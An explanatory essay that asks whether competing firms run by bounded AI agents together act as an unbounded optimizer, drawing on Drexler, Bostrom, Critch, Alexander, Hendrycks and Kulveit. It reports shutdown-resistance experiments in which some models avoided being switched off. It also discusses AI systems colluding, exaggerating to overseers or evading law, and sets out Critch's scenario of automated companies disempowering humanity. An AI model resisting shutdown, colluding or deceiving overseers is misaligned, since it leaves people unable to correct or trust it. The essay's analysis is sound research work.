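# Whether competing firms built from bounded AI agents form an unbounded optimizer

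## What the question asks

In writing about AI risk, an unbounded optimizer is a system that keeps pushing the world in one direction and never reaches a point where it has done enough. The usual example is one machine with one goal. Companies can use AI more modestly, with people deciding what the company is for and AI agents doing limited jobs inside it. These agents are programs that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one, and none has a goal larger than its job. But the companies still compete, and people often describe markets, bureaucracies and natural selection as optimizing without limit even though no part of them maximizes anything. The question is whether competing companies could together behave like an unbounded optimizer even if each of their AI agents stops when its job is done.

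### Tasks, agents and processes

A *bounded task* has a fixed scope, a fixed budget and an end, after which the system doing it has nothing further to pursue. Such a task can still require great skill. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) calls a system that does this kind of work an AI service, and gives Google's translation software as an example. The software's only goal is to translate the sentence it is given, and a far more intelligent translator would not need a broader goal.

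A *maximizing agent* is a single system that chooses whatever action it expects to score highest on one objective. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) uses the standard formal version, in which every possible outcome has a number, its utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability that the action leads to that outcome. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. For example, an agent bidding for a contract might choose between a low price, which is certain to win and earns 50, and a high price, which earns 120 but wins only half the time. If its utility is simply money, the expected utilities are 50 and 0.5 × 120 = 60, so it asks the high price. Utility could equally measure paperclips, because the definition specifies how the agent chooses but not what it pursues.

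An *optimizing process* is anything that reliably pushes the world towards a narrow set of outcomes, whether or not it represents a goal. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines this precisely enough to apply to physical objects. The definition requires a small set of target states, a much larger set of starting states from which the system moves towards the targets, and a tendency to keep moving towards the same targets when disturbed. A ball in a valley meets the definition because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if someone nudges it on the way. Billiard balls in motion don't meet it, because moving one of them midway changes where they come to rest.

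A building crew is a stronger example, because it will rebuild a wall that someone removes overnight. For Flint, the ball and the crew differ in degree, depending on how many kinds of disturbance each can withstand. A barrier across the slope stops the ball, but a robot with the job of getting the ball down would lift it over.

This definition doesn't require a system to have one part that optimizes and another that is optimized. A tree grows towards its full size, and sprouts again from the stump if someone cuts it down, but no part of the tree controls the growth. Similarly, a market of competing companies could be an optimizing process even if no part of it maximizes anything. But a ball in a valley is also an optimizing process, so we can't infer much from that label about whether a market resembles a maximizing agent.

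### Why open-ended goals worry researchers

Almost any open-ended goal gives an agent a reason to gain resources and to prevent anyone from stopping it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses the example of an agent whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. The agent will calculate more decimals the longer it runs, so it has a reason to keep people from switching it off. It will also calculate more with more computers, so it has a reason to acquire computers, and then the energy and materials to build others. Because pi has no last decimal, it always has these reasons. The goal involves no hostility to people, who matter to the agent only as a possible threat to its work or as matter it could put to another use. Agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, a pattern Bostrom calls instrumental convergence.

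A finite goal does not by itself remove the problem. In a footnote, Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it cannot be certain that they all meet the specification, and another inspection would slightly raise the probability that they do. Suppose, for illustration, that utility is 1 if there are 32 good paperclips and 0 otherwise, and that the agent is 99 per cent sure there are. One more inspection, with any repairs, raises this to 99.9 per cent, a gain of 0.009 in expected utility. The next raises it to 99.99 per cent, a gain of 0.0009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so if inspecting does not reduce its utility and it has nothing better to do, the agent always carries out another inspection, and gathers resources to do so. If each inspection instead reduces utility by 0.001, the agent stops after the first.

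The penalty on effort ended the work, and the limit of 32 had no effect. A bounded task therefore needs a budget and an end as well as a scope. Drexler considers such limits natural in practical work, where customers want results without undue cost or delay, and argues that gathering more resources than the task needs would then be waste.

Philosophers dispute how far the reasoning applies even to open-ended goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in Bostrom's statement: that power would help with many goals, and that agents with those goals will therefore seek it. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An AI agent with several goals might hold back in the same way, and to cause a catastrophe it would have to seek power despite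 almost any harm to people. Tarsney defends part of the original idea, arguing that power is useful, in a precisely defined sense, for most possible goals. But in many situations nobody can tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. The prediction is firmer for an agent with a real chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

One of the main experiments on resistance to shutdown, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, used a bounded task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) treats their work as the most comprehensive on the subject. They gave thirteen AI models a list of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and kept answering between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When instructed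 to comply with shutdown, o3 avoided it 2 per cent of the time and GPT-5 never did, but Grok 4 still did so 72 per cent of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that the resistance vanished in three leading models once the instructions explained how to comply. It also vanished when the models learned that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them.

A simple explanation for those results is that the models were trying to finish the list. If so, a bounded task can give a system a reason to resist interruption, but only until the task ends. The agent calculating pi would always have that reason, because its task never ends.

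### Three tests

The phrase "unbounded optimizer" runs together three properties, and a system can have one of them without the others.

A system has a *single objective* if its choices fit one consistent ranking of outcomes. For example, if it prefers road to rail and rail to sea, it does not also prefer sea to road. Drexler points out that an agent that acts only once, or never, meets this condition trivially, because it never makes two choices that could conflict. A program that issues one price and shuts down therefore has a single objective in this weak sense, but if someone alters the price a minute later, nothing restores it.

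*Steady direction* means that the system keeps moving the same way when someone replaces its parts or disturbs it. A thermostat set to 20 degrees has this property, because the heating comes on and warms the room again when someone opens a window. The thermostat lacks the third property, *no stopping point*, which holds only if no level of success, date or quantity of resources makes the system stop. The heating goes off at 20 degrees, and a bigger boiler or cheaper gas would not send the room to 25. This is still a stopping point even if the thermostat runs for thirty years. Flint's tree also has steady direction and a stopping point, since it grows back after damage but has a maximum height, beyond which it cannot transport sugars up and down the trunk.

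Suppose a trader prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples. If offered the right swaps, the trader will accept each one, end up with the original fruit, and be ready to start again. Getting a preferred fruit never ends the trading, but no consistent ranking fits the trader's choices, and the swaps make no overall progress.

A person who cares only about making money has all three properties. This example is a slightly purer version of another of Flint's cases. Such a person ranks outcomes by bank balance and finds a way around most obstacles, and, as Flint remarks, a bank balance has no upper bound.

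A group of companies could pass one of these tests and fail another. It might have no consistent ranking of outcomes and still never stop, or it might move steadily in one direction and eventually level off like the tree.

### Three freight companies

Three hypothetical freight companies, Ash, Birch and Cedar, serve the same customers in the same region. The owners of each company meet once a year to set its aims. Ash's owners want higher profits without dismissing any drivers. Birch's want to expand in chilled food. Cedar belongs to a family that wants a steady dividend and little else. AI agents do much of the daily work. They quote prices on request, plan the next day's routes, write advertisements, and list possible savings from the past quarter's bills. Each job has its own budget of time and money, and it ends when the agent delivers the quote, plan, advertisement or list.

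This is close to current practice. C.H. Robinson (2026), a large freight broker, reports that hundreds of connected AI agents work in its operations. According to Fortune's *AI is handling 100% of C.H. Robinson's customer quotes* (2026), an agent now answers every quote request in 31 seconds, whereas employees could answer only about 60 per cent and might take 20 minutes. But not all of the company's systems have jobs that end. *C.H. Robinson's next AI step* (FreightWaves, 2026) quotes the company's statement that a newer system, the Lean AI Engineer, "will run continuously" to improve day-to-day operations by studying their results. Looking for savings is the job most likely to become endless, because there is always another bill to check. The assumption for Ash, Birch and Cedar is that even this job ends on delivery.

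Open-ended pursuit could enter in several ways. A manager might define a job badly and tell the savings agent to continue for as long as it can find anything. Each job might also end but lead to another, so that the sequence never ends. A list of savings leads to new routes, which allow lower quotes, which bring in customers, and by then another quarter's bills are waiting. Or the owners may want more each year, in which case the agents serve a human desire that existed before them.

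It could also arise between the companies. When Ash cuts its prices, Birch and Cedar lose customers unless they cut theirs. Cedar's family asked only for a steady dividend, but to keep paying it, Cedar may now have to search for savings as hard as Ash does for higher profits. If Cedar holds back and closes, the remaining companies are the ones that searched hardest, even though nobody chose that result.

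One can apply the three tests to the group as a whole. Does any single ranking of outcomes fit what Ash, Birch and Cedar jointly bring about? Would the search for savings continue if Birch replaced all its AI agents with another supplier's? Is there any cost low enough that the search would stop?

Drexler holds that bounded services, however capable, do not add up to a maximizing agent, since a system of separate, competing parts need not maximize anything. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes*, treats the competition itself as the optimizer, a process that continues in much the same way whichever agents carry it out. Another view is that competition determines only the means, such as how quickly Cedar must automate, while owners still choose the ends and can spend their companies' earnings as they like. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive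 AI Services*, expects companies to merge the bounded jobs into one decision-making system, which may well have an unbounded goal such as maximizing shareholder value.

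## The view that bounded AI services do not add up to a maximizer

Writers on AI risk have often assumed that a group of highly capable AI systems would in effect act as one agent, but Drexler calls the case for this assumption "extraordinarily weak". If the assumption were right, bounded tasks would offer little protection, because Ash's pricing agent and Birch's routing agent could be parts of something with a goal of its own. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* instead describes a growing range of AI services, including the service of developing new ones, which together could cover any task people have. Some of the products are agents, which people order for particular jobs.

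### Intelligence without large goals

Part of the assumption's appeal comes from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They showed that if an agent's choices meet a few consistency conditions, the agent chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. But a system can meet these conditions without having a goal that it pursues as far as it can. A program that issues one price and shuts down meets them trivially, and Drexler adds that an agent that values all outcomes equally meets them too. So we can infer almost nothing about how much a system will try to change the world from its being rational in this sense.

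An agent's intelligence doesn't determine whether its goal is bounded either. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. People usually cite it as a warning that a highly intelligent machine could have a terrible goal. Drexler draws the more comforting conclusion that such a machine could also have a bounded goal, such as pricing one lorryload of cheese by noon. Ash's pricing agent might know a great deal about weather, fuel markets and the habits of cheesemakers, and use all of it to set that one price.

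Drexler argues that even a task as broad as curing cancer need not be given to a single AI system. He was replying to the AI researcher Nate Soares, who pointed out that a superintelligent system given this task might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Cancer research already consists of many jobs, such as developing techniques, running experiments and comparing funding proposals, and physicians and regulators oversee much of it. AI systems could do these jobs separately. The overall aim would still be enormous, but it would belong to the people and institutions directing the research. Likewise, a company can pursue more profit every year even though none of its agents does.

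Drexler expects these limits to tighten as competing companies improve their agents. Designing a vehicle well for one purpose removes what another purpose needs, so a racing car can't carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, Drexler writes that well-optimized components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination", since a company that pays for computing time will prefer a routing agent that spends all of it on routes.

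This argument holds only if the task has limits in space, time and scope, and the measure of success subtracts something both for the resources used and for unintended effects on people. Competition pushes companies to limit the resources they pay for, but it doesn't do the same for unintended effects. Ash doesn't pay for the noise its lorries make at night, so it has no commercial reason to prefer a routing agent that keeps them away from villages. Drexler suggests using AI models that predict human approval to penalize such effects. Ash could do that, but Birch might then quote a lower price by not doing so.

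In *Book Review* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander passes on a related worry that Drexler does not specifically discuss. AI services may be naturally better at tasks with a clear measure of success, such as raising a company's profits, than at vague ones, such as making the company socially responsible. Better services would then favor the aims that are easiest to measure, even if every service did exactly its job.

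### Many agents are not one agent

Even if each agent in the three companies maximizes something small, the group need not maximize anything. Drexler notes that there is no standard way to combine several agents' utilities into one, a problem on which economists have proved formal results. Rational agents can also reach an outcome that all of them like less than another available outcome. If Ash and Birch each cut prices by a tenth to win the other's customers, both may end up with the same customers and less money. A single agent running both companies for profit would not have made these cuts.

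An outsider can also deal with the companies one at a time. A cheesemaker can get a quote from Ash, show it to Birch, and ask Birch's agent to look for hidden charges in Ash's contract. If one agent ran both companies, the second opinion would come from the same source as the first. Drexler regards this as the more fundamental objection. Treating the group as a single agent wrongly assumes that nobody can talk to its members separately.

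Engineers already use such rivalry. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real photographs, and the images improve because the two have opposed tasks. People can similarly set AI systems to criticize each other's proposals. Drexler sees this as an advantage over relying on one powerful agent, because people would then have no independent source to check that agent against.

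### Why Drexler thinks collusion is fragile

All this depends on the systems not colluding. Drexler worries that several AI systems could give false answers that support one another, in pursuit of something their users don't want. Collusion is easier when there are few systems, when they have similar histories and goals, and when they deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others did. It is harder when some systems have the job of catching the others out, and when a single honest one can expose the deception. Drexler (2025) adds in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that it is also harder when the systems can communicate only through a few channels.

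Good engineering tends to make collusion between AI systems hard. Someone who wants a reliable answer will ask several different systems and have others check for mistakes. They will also tend to use fixed models that keep no memory between problems, and give each model only the information its task needs. Drexler concludes that adding untrustworthy systems can make the whole more trustworthy if people arrange them well.

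One objection is that systems much cleverer than people might all see that they would do better by cooperating, perhaps without communicating. In an extreme version that Drexler considers, each system infers from scraps of evidence that others like it exist and that they will all reason their way to the same plan. Drexler replies that systems this clever would also infer that others *unlike* them exist, including critics and competitors, and would see that collusion was risky or impossible.

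That answer depends on how much the systems differ. Ten copies of one model in ten different roles would offer much less protection, and so would a critic that gained from the deception. The argument shows that people can build groups of AI systems that resist collusion, but not that groups will resist it without being designed to.

Nobody designed the freight market. It has only three companies, which might all rent agents from the same supplier, and they quote for the same customers every week. This makes it easier for them to keep prices high together. But their interests are opposed, and any of them could win customers by undercutting the others. If they do compete, there is less danger of them acting as one agent, but competition also forces Cedar to keep cutting its costs, which is a danger too.

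### Planning, choice, execution and review

Large language models complicated this view because a single model could write, translate and program. In *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler (2023) admitted that the technology had moved far from anything he had anticipated, but thought his general model of AI development still fitted quite well. By then he was recommending "open agencies", which divide planning and action between separate roles, as an organization does, instead of giving both to a unitary agent. One very capable model could fill several roles, but having it criticize its own plans would weaken the protection against collusion.

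In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler (2026) describes a process in which AI systems compete to propose plans and find faults in them, and people choose between the plans with AI advice. Specialized systems then carry out the chosen plan as a set of bounded tasks, while other systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan and its aims. People already run large projects this way. For example, nobody who worked on the Moon landings understood everything about them, and no single agent controlled the whole project.

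Ash's owners could run it this way. They want higher profits without dismissing any drivers, so they ask several agents for proposals. One suggests sharing a depot with another haulier, and another suggests finding loads for lorries that now return empty. Other agents criticise both ideas. The owners choose the return loads and give an agent two weeks and a small budget to find customers. A few months later, a reviewing agent compares the extra income with the forecast, and the owners decide whether to continue.

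Drexler argues that such an arrangement avoids the problem of AI systems resisting correction, because revising the plan is already part of it. The agent looking for return loads has no larger project for the owners to interrupt. But the shutdown experiments give some reason for caution, because a few models resisted interruption in the middle of an ordinary list of math problems.

How the owners score the planning agents also matters. Suppose a plan would save Ash 100,000 a year, and the owners are 50 per cent likely to adopt it after an honest description and 90 per cent likely after an exaggerated one. If the score is the expected saving, the honest description scores 50,000 and the exaggerated one 90,000. If the score is instead the saving given that the owners adopt the plan, both descriptions score 100,000, and the agent gains nothing by exaggerating. Drexler recommends the second way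 of scoring, because an agent that aims to produce a result through its advice must also aim to get that advice accepted.

The owners still have to decide which planning agent to buy. If they buy the one whose plans sound most attractive, its developers have a reason to make it exaggerate, regardless of how it scored in training. Drexler accepts that competition will often favour systems that manipulate people's choices.

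### What Drexler concedes

The same pressure applies to services for the public. Drexler gives the examples of news stories that spread whether or not they are true, and foods that stimulate appetite regardless of health. A more relevant example is the chatbot XiaoIce, which its developers trained to form supportive emotional relationships and to keep conversations going for as long as possible. Each conversation is a bounded service, and the user may enjoy all of it. A company could sell millions of these conversations and do a good deal of harm without any of its systems having a long-term goal. Drexler thinks the problem of products that please the people they harm may be intractable.

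Selection could also turn services into something more like agents. Evolution produced human beings from ancestors with much simpler minds, and Drexler infers that the unintended emergence of dangerous agents from AI services "must be a real concern". He sees no clear boundary between a utility-maximizing agent and a system whose reactions were shaped by blind evolution. He asks for more research on the conditions that would produce strategic behaviour in systems that nobody built as agents.

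By 2026 Drexler had shifted his emphasis, stressing that developers optimize AI models to perform tasks, whereas organisms had to survive in order to leave descendants. An AI model can therefore reason about self-preservation without being organized around it. This seems right about training, but AI systems also go through selection in the market. Companies renew their contracts for agents that bring in money and cancel the others, and a company with poor agents may close. Drexler had observed in 2019 that the best way for software to avoid being discarded is to be useful. That requirement is much milder than an animal's need to stay alive, and it can favour obedient systems, but it still favours those that buyers want to keep.

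People could also build a maximizing agent on purpose. Drexler imagines a system with full internet access and the goal of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid to cause one. Advanced services would make such an agent easier to build. In the 2023 update, Drexler anticipates that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge fairly easily, and perhaps unavoidably. He therefore argues that safety also requires strong defences, since the people who deploy AI may be incompetent, irresponsible or malicious.

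### From "not a maximizing agent" to "safe"

Drexler argues that bounded services do not form a maximizing agent, but he writes that following the services model "by no means guarantees" a good outcome. His argument is strong on its main question, whether the companies have a *single objective*. Ash, Birch and Cedar want different things, and their price cuts can leave all of them worse off. This shows only that they need not share an objective. Their joint behavior might still fit some other ranking, such as one that puts cheaper freight first.

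On *steady direction*, Drexler's own account supports the case for an unbounded optimizer. He borrows the word *tropism* from biology, where it describes growth such as a shoot bending towards light. He finds tropisms in the economy as a whole towards much of what Bostrom expected from an agent with an open-ended goal. Useful software survives, competition improves technology, and systems gain resources by selling services or, sometimes, by theft and fraud. All this can happen through many separate jobs, without anyone planning the whole.

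Drexler insists that a tropism is not a will. It may be helpful to say that the economy wants better technology, but that doesn't make the economy an agent. This matters in practice because an economy can't hide a plan from regulators or wait for the right moment to carry it out. But a system can keep moving in one direction without a will. If Birch replaced all its agents with another supplier's, the new ones would look for savings just as the old ones had.

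The model also leaves open whether there is *no stopping point*. Each job ends, but the review leads to another plan, and nothing in the cycle determines when to stop. The obvious place to stop is at the choice of plans, where Ash's owners could decide that they have saved enough. Drexler expects people to keep such strategic decisions for themselves, but that leaves open what they will decide. The 2019 report allows that organizations may "hotly" pursue resources and survival even when doing so would only get in the way of the services they use. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk given the year before, Drexler (2018) was less worried about whether organizations would make aligned AI than about whether they were themselves aligned with general goals.

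In his most recent work, Drexler argues that rivalry might ease if AI makes total resources grow a thousandfold, because rivals will care less about their shares. The argument depends on the value of resources being logarithmic, so that each doubling adds the same value. If two rivals start with one unit each and the total grows from 2 to 2,000, a rival with half of it has 1,000 units and gains 6.9 on this scale (the natural logarithm of 1,000). A rival with 90 per cent has 1,800 units and gains 7.5. The extra 0.6 hardly justifies a fight in which both could lose the 6.9.

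Drexler is thinking mainly of rival powers in an AI race, and his reasoning fits Cedar less well. Cedar's family may not care much about a larger share, but they need the company to survive. On the same logarithmic scale, shrinking to a thousandth of its present size would be a loss of 6.9, equal to the gain from growing a thousandfold, and the loss grows without limit as the company's size approaches zero.

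## The view that competition is itself the optimizer

The need to survive may be enough to make Cedar search for savings as hard as its rivals do. On a second view, competition itself is therefore the unbounded optimizer, and its objective comes from what a company must do to stay in business. Anything that customers don't pay for and the law doesn't require is at risk, because a company that drops it can charge less. It makes little difference who owns the company, or whether people or AI agents do its work.

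The best-known statement of this view is Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Alexander takes the name of Moloch, an ancient demon, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, and uses it to answer the question of who keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it. He doesn't think Moloch exists. He talks about the system as if it were an agent to show how far it is from being one, since nobody is in a position to decide that it should stop.

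### A thousand fish farms

One of the essay's examples comes from *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), a repost of a piece Alexander wrote about five years earlier. A thousand competing companies each own a fish farm on the same lake. In clean water, each farm earns $1,000 a month. But each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month, so when all thousand pollute, none earns anything. Someone invents a filter that stops a farm's pollution and costs $300 a month to run. All the farmers install one, and each earns $700 a month.

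A farmer called Steve gets tired of paying for his filter and disconnects it. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own pollution, so he earns $999 while everyone else earns $699. The others start to copy him. If *n* farms have no filter, each of those earns 1,000 − *n* dollars, and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *n*. Disconnecting a filter raises *n* by one, so the owner gains $299 whatever the other farmers do. By the time 400 have done it, Steve earns $600, which is less than he made when everyone had a filter. But if he reconnected his own, he would earn only $301. Once 700 farms have disconnected, those with filters earn nothing, and even a farmer who objects to polluting on principle must disconnect or close.

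A farmer who disconnects his filter costs the thousand farms $1,000 in total but loses only $1 of it himself. The farmers can see the problem and could sign a pact to keep their filters on, but then one farmer, Mike, refuses to sign. He earns $999 while the rest earn $699, and the pact unravels. Dividing the lake into private plots wouldn't help, because waste drifts across the boundaries. In Alexander's solution, Steve declares himself King of the Lake and forces everyone to use a filter. Alexander also gives a real example, the northern cod fishery, which collapsed because nobody wanted to catch fewer fish and leave them for a competitor.

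Giving the work to AI agents with bounded tasks would not change the outcome. Suppose each farmer gives an agent an hour to find the largest saving in the month's bills. The agent identifies the filter as the largest saving and stops. All thousand agents complete their small tasks as asked, and all the farms end up earning nothing.

Alexander draws a general rule from this and thirteen other examples. In a competition for one thing, an opportunity arises to get more of it by sacrificing something else. Those who take the opportunity prosper, and those who refuse lose their place. Once everyone has taken it, their relative positions are the same as before, but whatever they sacrificed is gone. Nobody has to calculate for this to happen. In another example, rats on a crowded island make art until a sect begins spending all its time looking for food. The sect loses slightly fewer of its young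 in each generation, and eventually no rat on the island makes art.

In the essay, Alexander names four things that hold this process back: spare resources, physical limits, the need to satisfy customers and workers, and coordination. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia can't let its coffee get too bad or its wages too low, because it would lose its American customers and Ethiopian workers. A robot that picks coffee more cheaply removes the pressure to pay decent wages. He expects technology to weaken the first three restraints, so holding the process back would depend heavily on coordination.

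*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that this is too pessimistic, and that avoiding the conclusion takes little more than assuming people are 95 per cent selfish instead of wholly selfish. On the lake, whether that is enough depends on how the farmers can act on their concern for others. Suppose each farmer values a dollar to another farmer as much as 5 cents of their own. Disconnecting a filter costs the other farmers $999 between them, which counts as only about $50, so a farmer would still do it to gain $299. But suppose the farmers could hire a warden to enforce the filters for $1,000 a month. A farmer who paid the whole wage alone would be $300 worse off, but the others would gain $699,300 between them, which counts as nearly $35,000, so the farmer would be willing to pay.

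### The Production Web

Alexander's farmers are stuck in a system that none of them can change alone. Under Critch's idea of a robust agent-agnostic process, it may also hardly matter who the farmers are. The first example in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is a harmless one, a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them gets distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. The people in front choose the way, but they can change places with those behind and the group will still arrive. Critch adds that to keep one person away from the restaurant, it can be easier to persuade the whole group not to go.

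The Production Web, a much darker example, begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Competing technology companies use it in the management assistants they sell. These programs study a company's cash flow, messages and working habits and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff for them, and in some companies it replaces the chief executive. Companies that don't use it fall behind.

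The more automated a company is, the faster it can agree a deal, and the more a slow partner holds it up. Mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities come to trade with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they make everything they need, so they can operate without any outside company. One of them develops an engineering assistant that improves the management assistant. Within a few years software and robots have replaced nearly all the workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Banks run by people are now too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies.

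Goods are plentiful and very cheap, so few people have a reason to complain. Regulators can't follow the companies' transactions, and nobody can prove harm in court while consumers are doing so well. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut down their well-defended factories. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't, until no humans are left.

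Critch then tells the story again with the parts rearranged, and people die out in every version. In one, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, some banks automate and keep the companies' business, and regulators demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries must relax their own rules or fall behind. In a faster version, three software organizations begin covering the Earth with factories after little more than a year. Each factory takes about six hours to build and produces five more a day until its resources run out.

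Critch explains this by describing competitive pressure as a control loop, like a thermostat. When a company slows down, its customers go to a faster one. Suppose Birch's owners become uneasy and decide that a person must approve every quote, which takes until the next morning. The cheesemaker's purchasing agent needs an answer within a minute, so it books with Ash. If Birch's owners drop the rule, their quotes become automatic again. If they keep it until Birch closes, Ash and Cedar divide its customers, and quotes in the region are still automatic.

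This affects what people should do about the danger. One approach is to give every AI system a strong preference against harming humanity, and another is to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. Critch considers both valuable and arguably necessary. Some robust agent-agnostic processes might even protect people, such as a market in which private suppliers compete to provide good regulation.

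The story is less helpful on bounded tasks. Critch writes that each company's objective could loosely be described as maximizing production, and that its true objective is a large, opaque set of parameters left over from training. Software that runs a company for years with such an objective is very different from an agent that quotes a price and stops. The control loop doesn't depend on this difference, since Birch loses the cheesemaker whichever kind of system Ash uses. The ending may well depend on it, because to use up the farmland, companies have to keep expanding when no person wants them to, and Critch doesn't show how a series of limited jobs set by human owners would lead to that.

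### Selection among AI agents

Critch's story is mostly about companies. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies similar reasoning to the AI agents they use. Natural selection occurs in any population, living or not, that meets three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: the members vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others.

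Hendrycks expects AI agents to meet all three. They will vary because companies will adapt them to different jobs and give them different instructions. Developers make new versions by modifying or imitating old ones, and even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked before. Some agents will be cheaper or more accurate, and more companies will adopt those. Web browsers have already gone through something like this. Chrome spread while Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft built its replacement on the technology that Chrome uses.

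The traits that help an agent spread may be bad for people. Hendrycks imagines that some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while others tell theirs only not to get caught. The second kind has all the options of the first and a few more, so it will sometimes do better. Even a tiny advantage would be enough for it to take over the market. If the two kinds start with half the market each and the second spreads 1 per cent faster in each generation, it has more than 99 per cent of the market after 500 generations. This takes about 42 years if companies replace their agents once a month, but three weeks if the software revises itself every hour. Hendrycks therefore thinks that the number of generations matters more than the number of years.

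Hendrycks calls the agents that spread in this way selfish, a description of their behavior that implies nothing about their intentions. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it and become the fluke's next host. The fluke has no plan, but flukes that do this leave more descendants.

Bounded tasks do not prevent this kind of selection, because a design can stay in use after each task ends. Birch's routing agent plans the next day's routes and then stops running. Suppose one supplier's agents store their routes in a form that no other software can read. Birch would find it hard to change supplier, so this design would still be in use after more convenient ones had disappeared. Hendrycks compares two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other tightly integrated into a company's daily operations. The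 second is likely to last longer, even if it has no desire to survive.

Hendrycks has less evidence that competition is already making AI more dangerous. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov using explicit rules that people could inspect. Twenty years later AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger, but its decisions were far harder to understand. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that deceptive systems spread faster than honest ones. Hendrycks accepts that being useful also helps a system spread, and that enough coordination could prevent the competition on which his argument depends. Economists have long disputed whether markets select companies as neatly as they would have to for his argument to hold.

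### Institutions that no longer need people

Companies competed long before AI, and most people in rich countries have done well out of it. Anyone who argues that competition is dangerous has to explain why. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people in order to function.

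People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote, go on strike or boycott a company. They also influence them without trying, because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it.

In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and for over a century about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labor. Companies pay people to work, and then compete for their money by making things they want. If AI does the work, people lose this income, and companies lose much of their reason to make things for them, unless governments redistribute wealth on an unprecedented scale. Ash has to offer its drivers decent hours because they could otherwise go to Birch, and it carries cheese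 because people like its drivers can afford cheese. Self-driving lorries would remove Ash's reason to offer decent hours, and if machines also replaced most other workers, Ash would have less reason to carry cheese.

Governments have similarly depended on people, needing educated workers, willing soldiers, and citizens who mostly obeyed the law without constant force. Kulveit and colleagues draw on historical research that connects these needs with public schooling and wider political rights. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to represent its citizens. Harmful ideologies have also been limited by their need for surviving followers to spread them, but AI systems could spread them without human followers.

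None of this requires an AI system to seek power. A company that insists on human oversight becomes less competitive, and employing people involves payroll taxes and safety rules that don't apply to AI systems. When people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it, which speeds up the change. The companies that gain can spend their wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, making it harder to protect the remaining workers. At first this might look like prosperity, with people living comfortably on investments or state payments while controlling less and less of the economy. In the worst case, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford to live.

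*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the scenario as a flowchart from capable AI to widespread use, then to job losses, and finally to people who can't afford basic necessities. Because many agents contribute to the result and none intends it, much of the protection has to come late in the sequence, through how society adopts AI and supports people who have lost their incomes.

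A recent critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that such scenarios assume that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a strong assumption, because people who lose their wages stop buying things and people who fear losing them can still vote. Either could slow the investment that AI needs. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the danger and coordinate to stop it, but argue that companies' growing influence over politics and culture would make this difficult. Their argument is weakest for the early stages, when ordinary people still have most of the votes and much of the money.

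### Are the AI systems simply misaligned?

Several commenters on Critch's post thought the Production Web described a familiar problem. The companies end up doing things their owners don't want, so the AI systems running them must be misaligned with those owners. Companies with well-aligned systems would automate just as fully and trade just as fast, but would still serve their shareholders. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that competition could force companies to produce efficiently without determining what anyone did with the proceeds.

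Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that it is unsafe to treat a very nearly aligned system as perfectly aligned. Multiplying 1 by itself a million times still gives 1, but doing the same with 0.9999 gives less than a trillionth of a trillionth. So if a company makes a million automated decisions, and each loses 0.01 per cent of what the owners wanted, almost nothing they wanted will be left. This calculation assumes that the errors build on one another and that nobody corrects them. Owners who checked every so often could prevent most of the loss, so its size depends heavily on whether boards keep checking when their rivals have stopped.

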